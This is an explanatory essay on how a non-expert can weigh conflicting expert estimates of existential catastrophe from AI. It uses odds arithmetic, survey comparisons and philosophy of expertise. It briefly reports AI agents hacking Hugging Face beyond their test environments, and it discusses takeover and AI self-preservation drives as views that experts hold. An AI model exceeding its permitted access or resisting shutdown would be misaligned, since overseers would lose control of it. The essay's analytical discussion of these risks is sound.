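# Choosing between conflicting expert estimates of catastrophic AI risk: when to prefer a sceptic

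## The disagreement, and what it means to prefer one expert

The people who build and study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how likely it is to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's control over its future. Many of them state their estimate as a percentage, known as p(doom). Published figures run from almost zero to almost 100%, and scientists who developed the technology together give very different figures. A reader with no training in the subject cannot assess the technical arguments alone, and so has to decide whose estimate to rely on, and how much.

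### The published estimates

Yann LeCun's estimate is near the bottom of the range. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's equivalent of a Nobel Prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on deep learning, the neural-network technique behind present-day AI. Formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, he has since founded AMI Labs. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports from an interview that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. The figure usually attributed to him, below 0.01%, dates from April 2024 and is among the estimates listed in Grey and Segerie (2025), *The AI Risk Spectrum*. He is a little more guarded in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (September 2026), where he calls any guess a wild one but thinks doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". His reasons have not changed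 much since 2023, when he said in TIME's *Yann LeCun* that making AI safe is an engineering problem, like making jet airliners safe, and that intelligence does not entail a wish to dominate.

Hinton, who left Google in 2023 and won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024, puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction within the next few decades at 10% to 20%. He most recently defended this figure in a *Guardian* interview of 13 October 2026. According to *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026), Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had called the figure "not grounded on science", and Hinton answered that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. He said nobody would board a bus after hearing that it had a 10% chance of crashing. A month earlier, he had told the BBC's *Newsnight* that 10% seemed a not unreasonable estimate and that 1% would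 be silly, according to *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. That was the same week as the warning CBS News covered in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*.

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Amodei on AI* (Axios, 2025) reports that in September 2025 he gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go really well, and said he hates the term p(doom). In the June 2026 Bloomberg interview *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he kept to a range of 10% to 25%, this time for the collapse of civilization, and argued that his company's work lowers the probability more than it raises it.

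Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, gives the highest estimate. Grey and Segerie reported it as 99.9% in September 2025, and Axios as 99.99% a year later. Grey and Segerie also list Bengio at 20% (a figure he gave in July 2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety above 80%, the writer and researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky above 95%, and the investor Marc Andreessen at 0%. They cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a mean estimate of 14.4% for the next hundred years. The median was 5%, so a minority with high estimates pulled the mean up.

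None of these people has measured the risk. Hinton told CNN, in a remark that Axios reprints, that anybody who offers such a probability "is really just making a wild guess". He still claims to know roughly how large the risk is. In an interview that Fortune covered, he said the chance of an AI takeover was very likely more than 1% and very likely less than 99%, and he ruled out 1% again on *Newsnight* with the word "silly". LeCun rules out a chance as high as 1%. Huang's complaint about missing science is fair, but it counts just as much against an estimate near zero, which no experiment supports either.

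### How an unprecedented event can have a probability

A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. A person with a credence of 20% in an event thinks it as likely as drawing the one red ball from a bag of five. A frequency, by contrast, is calculated by counting past cases. Grey and Segerie point out that estimates of AI risk rest instead on theory and expert judgement about events that have never occurred, and that there is no standard method for producing them.

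Even without past cases, some estimates are better than others. Before July 1969 nobody had landed on the Moon, yet an engineer could reasonably estimate the first attempt's chance of success by splitting the flight into stages, judging each from tests of the engines and guidance, and multiplying the probabilities. Bengio arrived at his 20% in a similar way. He told the Australian broadcaster ABC that his inputs included a 50% chance of AI reaching human-level abilities within a decade and a more than 50% chance that AI, or people using it, would then turn the technology against humanity on a large scale. Those two multiply to more than 25%, so he must have allowed for something else that lowers the total.

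Splitting an estimate into parts shows what else a person has to believe, although each part is still a judgement, not a measurement. Someone who accepts the 50% chance of human-level AI but puts the overall risk of catastrophe at 0.1% must also believe that the chance of catastrophe once such AI exists is 0.2%, or one in 500. Other people can then ask for the reasons behind that figure.

### Two invented experts

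Real estimates are awkward for arithmetic because they differ in the event and period they cover as well as in the number. In a simpler, invented example, a sceptic puts the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.1%, and an alarmed expert puts it at 20%. A sceptic here is an expert whose estimate of this risk is far below most other experts', and an alarmed expert is one whose estimate is high enough (usually 10% or more) to call for urgent action. Each figure is the expert's own judgement, before any allowance for the other's. The alarmed expert's figure is the top of Hinton's range, and the sceptic's is ten times LeCun's upper limit.

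The gap of 19.9 percentage points between the two estimates understates the disagreement, which odds show better. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, p/(1−p), so 20% becomes 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4, and 0.1% becomes 1 to 999. The alarmed expert's odds are about 250 times the sceptic's. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. An even chance has log-odds of zero, and multiplying the odds by ten always adds 2.30.

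| Estimate | Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ceiling of LeCun's 2024 figure | 0.01% | 1 to 9,999 | −9.21 |
| The invented sceptic | 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −6.91 |
| Bottom of Hinton's and Amodei's ranges | 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.20 |
| The invented alarmed expert | 20% | 1 to 4 | −1.39 |
| Even chance | 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| Yampolskiy, 2025 listing | 99.9% | 999 to 1 | +6.91 |
| Yampolskiy, 2026 listing | 99.99% | 9,999 to 1 | +9.21 |

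Yampolskiy's two figures are as far apart in log-odds as 50% and 91%, though they look like the same number rounded differently. LeCun's upper limit equals 100% minus Yampolskiy's later figure, so being that sure of safety takes as much evidence as Yampolskiy's later confidence in doom.

The likelihood ratio measures how strong that evidence is. It is how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. If a smoke detector sounds in 90 of 100 kitchen fires and on 3 of 100 evenings of ordinary cooking, its alarm has a likelihood ratio of 90/3, or 30. Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds. If the odds of a fire tonight were 1 to 999, the alarm raises them to 30 to 999, a probability of about 3%.

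Suppose some news about AI is three times as probable in a world headed for catastrophe as in a safe one, and that both invented experts agree about this. The alarmed expert's odds of catastrophe rise from 1:4 to 3:4, or from a probability of 20% to 43%. The sceptic's probability rises from 0.1% to 0.3%. Both have moved by the same 1.10 in log-odds, though to an onlooker the sceptic seems to have ignored the news. Raising the sceptic from 0.1% to 20% would take evidence about 250 times as probable in a world headed for catastrophe as in a safe one, and the same evidence would raise the alarmed expert from 20% to 98%.

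Experts often disagree about the ratio itself. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin quotes Hinton as saying that people used to dismiss rogue agents as science fiction, "and it's all happened". LeCun told Forlini that the agents did exactly what their makers had asked, inside test environments that were "leaky and horribly designed". On his reading, careless engineering would produce such an incident whether or not AI is on course for disaster, so the ratio is close to 1 and his estimate stays the same.

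Waiting to see what happens may not show which expert is right. Forecasters are usually judged on calibration, the match between their stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of a hundred events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 20%, about twenty occur. A single event is usually too little to judge by. Suppose there is no catastrophe by 2100. The sceptic gave that outcome 99.9% and the alarmed expert 80%, so the likelihood ratio in the sceptic's favour is 99.9/80, or about 1.25. Someone who began by trusting the two equally would, after about 75 years without a catastrophe, put only about 56% of their trust in the sceptic. A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence, favouring the alarmed expert by a factor of 200, but there might be no survivors to use it.

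### What preferring the sceptic can mean

A person who says "I prefer the sceptic" may mean that they adopt the sceptic's estimate, give it more weight than the other expert's, or act as if it were true. These are easy to confuse, and they lead to very different conclusions.

Adopting the number is the most extreme. Let w be the weight on the sceptic and 1 − w the weight on the alarmed expert, and take the plain weighted average:

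w × 0.1% + (1 − w) × 20%

The weighted average equals 0.1% only if (1 − w) × 19.9% is zero, which requires w to be 1. Other ways of averaging give different results between the two estimates, but none gives 0.1% while the alarmed expert has any weight. If the weights are the probabilities that each expert is right, adopting the sceptic's number means being certain that the alarmed expert is wrong. No later evidence could change that, because no likelihood ratio, however large, can raise a probability of zero.

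This may seem too strict, since patients follow one doctor over another every day without declaring the second worthless. But when the doctors say 15% and 20%, ignoring one changes the estimate very little. When a sceptic says 0.1% and an alarmed expert says 20%, ignoring the alarmed expert removes the number that would have supplied nearly the whole answer. If the sceptic gets nine times the alarmed expert's weight, the average is 2.09%, and 2 of those percentage points come from the alarmed expert. Even at 99 to 1, the average is 0.3%, three times the sceptic's estimate.

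Someone can give the sceptic more weight, even much more, and still end up with an estimate many times higher than the sceptic's. Weighting the two experts equally gives an average of 10.05%, and weighting the sceptic three to one gives 5.1%. Someone who gives the sceptic enough weight to reach 2% has preferred the sceptic in a legitimate sense, but their estimate is still about twenty times the sceptic's.

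A reader can reasonably adopt one expert's estimate unchanged only if that expert has already taken other experts' views into account. In a June 2024 question-and-answer session with METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, Hinton gave two figures: more than 50% on his own impression, and 10% to 20% after allowing for what other people think. The 10% to 20% he gives publicly therefore already reflects some of LeCun's optimism, and a reader who averages it with LeCun's estimate counts LeCun's view twice. Likewise, if a sceptic's 0.1% already allowed for the views of more worried experts, averaging it with their estimates would count those views twice, and the sceptic's own impression would have to be lower than 0.1%.

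Whether someone acts as if the sceptic were right depends on how burdensome a precaution is, as well as on how large they believe the risk to be. Suppose a precaution is worth taking only if the risk is above 5%. A person who believes the risk is 2.09% would turn it down, as would a firm believer in 0.1%, and an observer could not tell them apart from this choice. If a less burdensome precaution were worth taking at any risk above 1%, the first person would accept it and the second would refuse. A government can therefore refuse one burdensome measure without sharing the sceptic's view, so its refusal is poor evidence that it does.

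### What a non-expert can do

The non-expert can pick one of the two estimates, combine them, or suspend judgement. Picking one makes sense for someone with strong grounds to think the other expert's number is worthless, but a non-expert is unlikely to have such grounds. Combining them requires less knowledge because the weights can be rough, though the non-expert still needs some basis for choosing them. Suspending judgement, which here would mean leaving the whole range from 0.1% to 20% open, works for belief but not for action. It looks like the most modest option, and Hinton's admission that nobody knows how to make a proper estimate supports it. But elections are held and laws are passed before the experts agree, and a voter who opposes every precaution until they do votes exactly as a convinced sceptic would.

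Whichever of these a person leans towards, the order of work matters. The first step is to check that the experts mean the same event over the same period. Amodei's estimate is for things going "really, really badly" and Hinton's is for humanity being wiped out, so the two should not be averaged as they stand. The next step is to consider each expert's competence on this particular question, what they stand to gain, and how their earlier forecasts turned out, and then to assess their arguments so far as an outsider can follow them. Only after this is there a basis for weighting the estimates. It is safer to set the weights before calculating the total, because anyone who sees the total first can nudge the weights towards the more comforting answer. Large groups are harder to weight, such as the more than 100 experts behind the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, because people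 who have read the same papers do not form their views independently. The decision about what to do comes last, because it also depends on the downsides of each precaution and whether it can wait.

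## Check that the experts are estimating the same thing

Two experts can give very different p(doom) percentages without disagreeing, because they may be estimating different things, and people who quote the numbers often leave out what was being estimated. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, collects three estimates of the chance of human extinction. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put it above 10% over the next decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put it at about 50% but gave no end date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% over the next three years, assuming no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. If Williams thought there was only a one in ten chance that neither would happen, and that either would remove the danger, his overall estimate would be 7%, the lowest of the three.

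Before comparing estimates, a reader needs to know what event each estimate covers, over what period and on what condition, and whether the expert assumes people will take countermeasures.

### The event

Experts can give very different probabilities for two events that could both be called an AI disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and forecasters. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results of Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The median expert gives a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years is 1% if AI progresses slowly and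 5% if it progresses rapidly.

A catastrophe that killed 10% of humanity would kill more than 800 million people, but it need not be existential, because the other 90% would survive. A sudden extinction would also meet LEAP's definition, so nobody can consistently think it more likely than the death of at least 10%. But AI systems could permanently take every important decision out of human hands without killing anyone. Such permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, but it would not count towards LEAP's figure.

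Well-known individual estimates are often vaguer than this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Amodei's range as the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", and Bengio's estimate is for AI that "turns out catastrophic". Either description could include a collapse from which civilization recovers. LeCun's reassurance is about AI wiping out humanity, so a person could agree with him about that and still accept Amodei's range.

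### The time span

Someone who gives a 10% chance of catastrophe in the next decade, and thinks every later decade equally risky, is committed to a 54% chance by the end of 2100. About 7.4 decades remain until then, and the chance of getting through all of them is 0.9 to the power 7.4, or 46%. Spread evenly over the same period, the invented alarmed expert's 20% by 2100 comes to about 3% a decade. Hubinger's "above 10%" would therefore be more than three times as high per decade, although it looks lower than 20%.

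An equal risk in every decade is a strong assumption, though. Someone who expects the outcome to depend on the first few years of very powerful AI might say 10% for this decade and 12% for the whole century. Only the expert can say how they think the risk is spread over time.

Asking about a longer period can bring the estimates of opposed camps surprisingly close. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts), and 11 worried domain experts, and had them study and debate AI risk for eight weeks. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the sceptics ended at a median of 0.12% for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 and the worried group at 20%, almost exactly the invented pair. The institute then asked about the next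 thousand years, and counted major declines in population and very low well-being along with extinction. The medians were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group. The ratio of the worried group's odds to the sceptics' fell from about 200 to about 1.6.

The two groups' disagreement about 2100 went beyond wording. Both answered the same question, under one strict definition (extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years), and their final estimates still differed by more than a hundredfold. When the institute asked about a longer period, it also broadened the event, so nobody can tell how much of the convergence came from the extra time. Timing clearly mattered, since the sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, and the worried group's was 2045, so a sceptic who calls the risk negligible may mean that it is negligible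 this century.

### The condition

LEAP's median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people by 2100 if progress is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is no more than a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by then. One newspaper could report the risk as 2% and another as 10%, and both would be quoting the same panel about the same event and date. Neither figure is the panel's overall estimate, which would also depend on how likely the experts think each scenario is.

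Sceptics and alarmed experts often disagree about whether a condition such as "if we build superintelligence" will come true. Klainerman, a mathematician who considers fears of extinction exaggerated, doubts that AI can invent new concepts or keep improving itself without people, and expects people to keep making the major advances in AI for the foreseeable future. Someone with that view can give a very low overall risk without having any opinion on how dangerous a superintelligent machine would be. A reader learns almost nothing from comparing that figure with an estimate that assumes superintelligence is built.

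### Countermeasures

An expert's estimate can be a warning about what will happen if nobody acts, or a prediction that already allows for people acting. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate AI risks in two scenarios for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In the first, governments and companies carry on as they are. In the second, they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, the mean probability of a catastrophe within five years was 21.5% in the first scenario and 12% in the second. For a competitive race between developers, it was 16.6% in the first and 7% in the second.

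"Catastrophe" here could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so these percentages cannot be used as anyone's p(doom). But the same experts roughly halved their estimates when the assumption changed. Saeri and colleagues described the efforts in a single sentence, to avoid anchoring people on particular numbers, and acknowledge that experts may have pictured different policies.

Williams's 70% estimate leaves out regulation and a coordinated slowdown. LeCun's low estimate, by contrast, seems to assume that engineers will do the safety work, as his comparison of AI with jet airliners does. Anyone who cites his number as a reason to skip that work has removed one of the assumptions behind it.

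### How wording moved the answers of 2,778 researchers

The most quoted survey figures come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and offered most of them $50 to take part. They received 2,778 responses, 15% of the working addresses, and published the results in 2025 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*.

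Each participant received one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In a separate question, all participants were asked to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point, and to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

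| What the respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI causes it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| Extremely bad outcome, given high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

Loss of control is only one way in which AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it cannot be more probable than all the ways together. Yet the median estimate was 10% for loss of control and 5% for all the ways together. Comparing medians exaggerates the inconsistency, because people answer in round numbers and the median jumps from 5% to 10% as soon as half of them say 10% or more. The share who said 10% or more was 51% for loss of control and 47% for all the ways together, a difference that chance could produce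 between random groups of this size.

The difference between the means is harder to explain. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 16.2% for the first version and 9% for an extremely bad outcome. The latter question assumes very powerful AI and includes disasters other than extinction, which should raise the estimate. Respondents may have given lower numbers because they had to divide 100% among five outcomes. So "5%", "9%", "16%" and "about half say at least 10%" are all accurate reports of one survey.

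Wording had larger effects elsewhere. Grace and colleagues found that the researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at all tasks by 2047. The forecast didn't reach 50% for machines being able to take over all occupations until 2116, although the two achievements are nearly the same. They also cite an experiment by others in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI fell by nearly six orders of magnitude when the question included examples of rare events. Researchers may be less suggestible. Still, a form that encourages answers in whole percentages makes it awkward to give an answer like the invented sceptic's 0.1%.

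In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, several AI researchers objected to AI Impacts' survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, had declined to take part. He thought many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and he disliked having to assume that machines will one day outperform people at everything. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam regretted taking part because the questions didn't specify how extinction would happen. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face pointed out that the organisers had left out the main conferences on AI ethics, and she suspected that junior researchers were more likely to reply. Other critics noted that some of AI Impacts' funding came from backers of effective altruism, a movement that prioritises AI risk.

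Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied in October 2025. Grace's *FAQ* explains that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so unconcerned people were not quitting when extinction came up. About 10% said they had a particular interest in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The median was also 5% among those who had given the subject little or no thought. On Mitchell's point about junior researchers, Grace and colleagues had found that seniority made little difference.

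The 5% median among people who had hardly thought about the subject is good evidence that committed worriers did not produce the headline figure. It is a much weaker reply to Dietterich, since those people read the same questions as everyone else, and people with no settled view are probably more easily swayed by a question. Grace accepts that answers shift with the framing and that it is unclear how many respondents had literal extinction in mind. She offers the numbers as rough guesses which show that concern is common among AI researchers. A sceptic who claims that nobody in the field is worried is therefore wrong, but the numbers do not establish that the true risk is anywhere near 5%.

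The figures are also getting old. Grace ran another round in 2024 and wrote in the same reply that its results were coming soon, but in November 2026 *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* still used the 2023 answers as its human benchmark. An audience at Harvard University later gave a mean of 50.5% on an adapted version of the first question, which added the word "unimpeded", but that is not a newer measure of the researchers' views. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the difference to several causes, including the added word, the passage of time and an audience that had chosen to attend.

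### Putting two numbers on the same footing

Some mismatches cannot be corrected by calculation. In February 2026, before a Summit on Existential Security for leaders in AI safety and related fields, attendees estimated the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. Compared with LEAP's 2% and 10% for the same date, the median makes the safety leaders look 2.5 to 12.5 times as worried as the wider panel.

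But the summit question included disempowerment without any deaths, and one attendee who put extinction below 10% saw a significant chance of disempowerment. It also covered any cause, including nuclear war and pandemics, whereas LEAP's figures were for AI alone. LEAP's experts had to assume a particular pace of progress, while the attendees used their own expectations. The attendees were also people whose work had brought them to a meeting about existential risk. To compare the surveys, we would first need to know how much of the 25% came from AI, and how much of that involved mass death.

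A mismatch in the condition is easier to deal with. Suppose one expert says there is a 30% chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 if AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental work arrives before then, and another says 2% with no condition. The first expert's overall probability is

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if such AI arrives) × P(it arrives) + P(catastrophe if it does not) × P(it does not)

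The chance of arrival should be the first expert's own, because using anyone else's would mix two people's beliefs. If the expert has never given one, a survey estimate can be used instead. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median LEAP expert gives an 80% chance that before 2100 most of the panel will agree that such AI exists. If we assume that weaker AI poses no risk, the first expert's overall estimate is 30% × 80%, or 24%. The gap between the experts shrinks from 28 percentage points to 22, so nearly four-fifths of the original gap reflects real disagreement.

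The table shows how the result depends on that chance of arrival.

| First expert's chance that such AI arrives | Overall estimate | Gap to the second expert's 2% | Ratio of the experts' odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unconverted | 30% | 28 points | 21 |
| 80% | 24% | 22 points | 15.5 |
| 50% | 15% | 13 points | 8.6 |
| 10% | 3% | 1 point | 1.5 |

Converting the second expert's number instead shows where the experts disagree. If the second expert also thinks arrival is 80% likely, an overall 2% means a 2.5% chance of catastrophe once such AI exists. That is far below 30%, so the two disagree about how dangerous the technology is. If the second expert thinks arrival is only 10% likely, the same 2% means a 20% chance of catastrophe once it exists. The experts then nearly agree about the danger and should be debating how likely the technology is to arrive.

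The gap between the invented sceptic's 0.1% and the alarmed expert's 20% can't be explained this way, because both are unconditional estimates of the same event by 2100. If the alarmed expert sees an 80% chance that very powerful AI arrives by then, the 20% implies a 25% chance of catastrophe once it exists. A sceptic who shared that 25% but still estimated 0.1% overall would have to put the chance of arrival this century at 0.4%. Few sceptics are likely to think that. The median estimate in the sceptical group that the Forecasting Research Institute recruited in 2023 was 90%, for AI that beats human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The sceptic's low estimate therefore has to come from confidence that such AI would be safe.

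### Questions to put to a quoted number

A reader who meets a percentage in an article or an interview can ask:

- What would have to happen for the event to count? Would everyone have to die, or a tenth of humanity, or could people survive without control over their future? Does AI have to be the cause?
- By what date?
- Does the estimate begin with an "if", and how likely does the expert think that is?
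- Does it allow for new laws, safety research and public alarm, or does it assume that everyone carries on as now?
- If it comes from a survey, is it a median or a mean, who answered, when, and what exactly did the question say?

You can often answer most of these questions by reading the original interview or questionnaire. When you can't, the number you have may still limit what the expert's estimate could be. Irving's 50% has no end date, so to be consistent, his estimate for the period up to 2100 can't be higher than 50%, but it could be far lower.

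## Judge who is an expert on this question, and what they stand to gain

When two estimates cover the same event and period and still differ two hundredfold, a reader who cannot judge the subject can at least find out about the people. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls this the novice/2-expert problem and compares it to a juror's. The juror did not see the crime, but can find out whether each eyewitness was really there and has good eyesight. Goldman asks whether similar checks work on people who claim to know something rather than to have seen it. He lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use:

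- the arguments each expert gives, both for their own view and against the rival's
- whether other experts agree
- how qualified people rate the two, including through degrees, jobs and prizes
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

Credentials and interests are usually the easiest to look up, so it makes sense to check them before forecasting records, arguments and the number of experts on each side.

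### Which expertise is relevant

Goldman defines an expert in a subject as someone who holds far more true beliefs about it than most people do and can use them to answer new questions. Nobody can show that they meet this standard on existential catastrophe from AI, because the questions that matter most have no confirmed answers. But an outsider has some hope of recognising a weaker kind of expert that Goldman also describes, who knows the evidence thoroughly and knows what leading researchers make of it, though they may still have reached the wrong conclusion.

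Several professions know part of what an estimate requires.

| Background | What it helps to judge | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Building AI | What present systems can do, and how soon much stronger ones may arrive | How a system more capable than its makers would behave |
| Studying AI safety | Whether methods of controlling AI work, and how they fail | How companies and governments will respond |
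| Forecasting | How to turn mixed evidence into a sensible probability | The technical details, and events many decades away |
| History of technology | How societies have adopted or restrained dangerous inventions | Whether AI resembles those inventions |

People who build AI know most about whether and when very powerful AI will arrive. Their experience helps less in judging how dangerous it would be, since nobody has yet operated such a system.

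LeCun, Hinton and Bengio have about the best credentials anyone could have in building AI. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, an essay written after Hinton's public warning of May 2023, recommends giving them more weight than most other sources, but giving any single expert less weight on this question than on most others. Each of the three had worked on neural networks for 30 to 40 years, including a long stretch when the method produced little, and events proved them right. But they knew less about the newest models than the people building them, and like almost everyone else they had failed to foresee how fast AI would improve. Physicists could predict the power of an atomic bomb, but the essay argues that nobody has comparable expertise about the course of AI.

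A reader cannot use these credentials to choose between LeCun and Hinton. The two men shared the Turing Award for work on the same technique, so it is as good a reason to believe Hinton as to believe LeCun.

### Epistemic trespassing

The chemist Linus Pauling won two Nobel Prizes and then promoted vitamin C as a treatment for cancer. When medical researchers tested high doses and did not find the promised effects, he accused them of fraud and careless science. *On “Epistemic Trespassing” and Intellectual Modesty* takes this example from the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2019), who calls what Pauling did "epistemic trespassing". A trespasser is competent in one field but passes judgement in another without the competence it needs.

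Both alarmed experts and sceptics make claims outside their fields. Someone can be skilled at designing neural networks without knowing how governments will regulate them or what a mind cleverer than ours would want. Hinton goes beyond his field when he estimates the chance of a takeover, and so does LeCun when he says that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. Other people have much less relevant expertise. Among the sceptics, Klainerman is a mathematician and Andreessen an investor. Senator Ted Cruz has called the risk "scary as hell", according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. A reader can reasonably give all three less weight than someone who has worked on the problem.

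AI safety researchers may not be the only people with relevant expertise. *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* raises an objection to Ballantyne about who gets to define the boundaries of a field. This matters for AI safety, which many people entered because they already thought the danger was real. If only members of that field are qualified to speak, most sceptics are trespassers by definition and their disagreement never counts. Similarly, if only people who build commercial AI systems could speak about their dangers, many people who worry about those dangers would be excluded.

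A fairer test is how an expert behaves outside their own field. Levy and Varley accept in *Mind the guardrails* that outsiders often have skills and evidence that carry over, but argue that they must also know whom to defer to and take those people's opinions very seriously. Hinton passes at least part of this test. His own impression was a risk of more than 50%, but he lowered his public estimate to 10% to 20% because other people disagreed. A sceptic who had moved from 0.01% to 1% for the same reason would pass it too.

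Experts can also go beyond facts and make value judgements. Worsnip, in *Deference to Experts*, gives the example of an epidemiologist who knows how a virus spreads but has no special authority on whether slowing it is worth disrupting a child's education. Hinton's 10% is a factual estimate, but his remark that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing is a judgement about which risks are acceptable. A reader has as much standing as he does to make that judgement.

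### Levy's case against ranking experts

The philosopher Neil Levy (2024) argues in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that novices cannot use Goldman's criteria to settle a lasting dispute, because applying any of them well takes the expertise that novices lack. Both sides of such disputes usually include people with excellent credentials. For example, Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, lent his reputation to the people who cast doubt on climate science. Comparing interests is no easier. Climate sceptics may take money from industry, but climate scientists need grants and want prestige, and Levy doubts that an outsider can tell which pressure distorts judgement more. A novice who judges the dispute anyway is doing what Pauling did, with even less training.

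According to Levy, people use the criteria for judging experts to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts the major universities will trust a professor from one of them, while someone who trusts a fringe institute will check credentials just as carefully and believe the institute's fellow. Checking more carefully therefore doesn't help a person who starts by trusting the wrong institutions.

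This is a strong argument against expecting the criteria to identify the better expert. Levy accepts, though, that they screen out some unreliable sources, and that a reminder to check someone's funding or qualifications can be useful. That may be enough for a reader facing estimates of 0.1% and 20%, who needs only rough weights. Suppose the checks persuade this reader to trust one of the two invented experts three times as much as the other. The plain weighted average is 5.1% if they favour the sceptic and 15% if they favour the alarmed expert, so favouring the wrong one changes the result by no more than a factor of three.

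Levy's doubts also count against adopting the sceptic's number. To bring the average down to 1%, a reader would have to trust the sceptic about 21 times as much as the alarmed expert. If novices cannot rank experts reliably, they cannot justify that ratio. Levy could reply, correctly, that giving the two equal weight is also a judgement about them, and that a novice has no better grounds for it. But someone who has to act needs some weights, and equal ones at least do not depend on having detected a difference that may not exist.

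His problem is also less severe here than in the climate case. The same institutions honoured both LeCun and Hinton, so a reader does not have to choose between rival institutions to decide whether they are serious scientists.

### Whether sceptics know the safety literature

If the only expertise an outsider can recognise is knowledge of the evidence and arguments, it would help to know who has that knowledge. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses. The participants rated how well they knew various technical terms and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI.

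Their answers formed two clusters. People who thought future AI would be a tool without goals of its own tended to think that we could always switch it off and that others overstated the risks. Field calls this the "AI as controllable tool" view. The other cluster held the "AI as uncontrollable agent" view, that advanced systems will develop a drive for self-preservation and that researchers should worry about catastrophe.

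| Average agreement (1 = strongly disagree, 5 = strongly agree) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
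| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The safety researchers' column needs caution. They make up only about 9% of the sample, and their averages are all multiples of one-seventh, so there were probably just seven of them. Most had also taken part in the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey.

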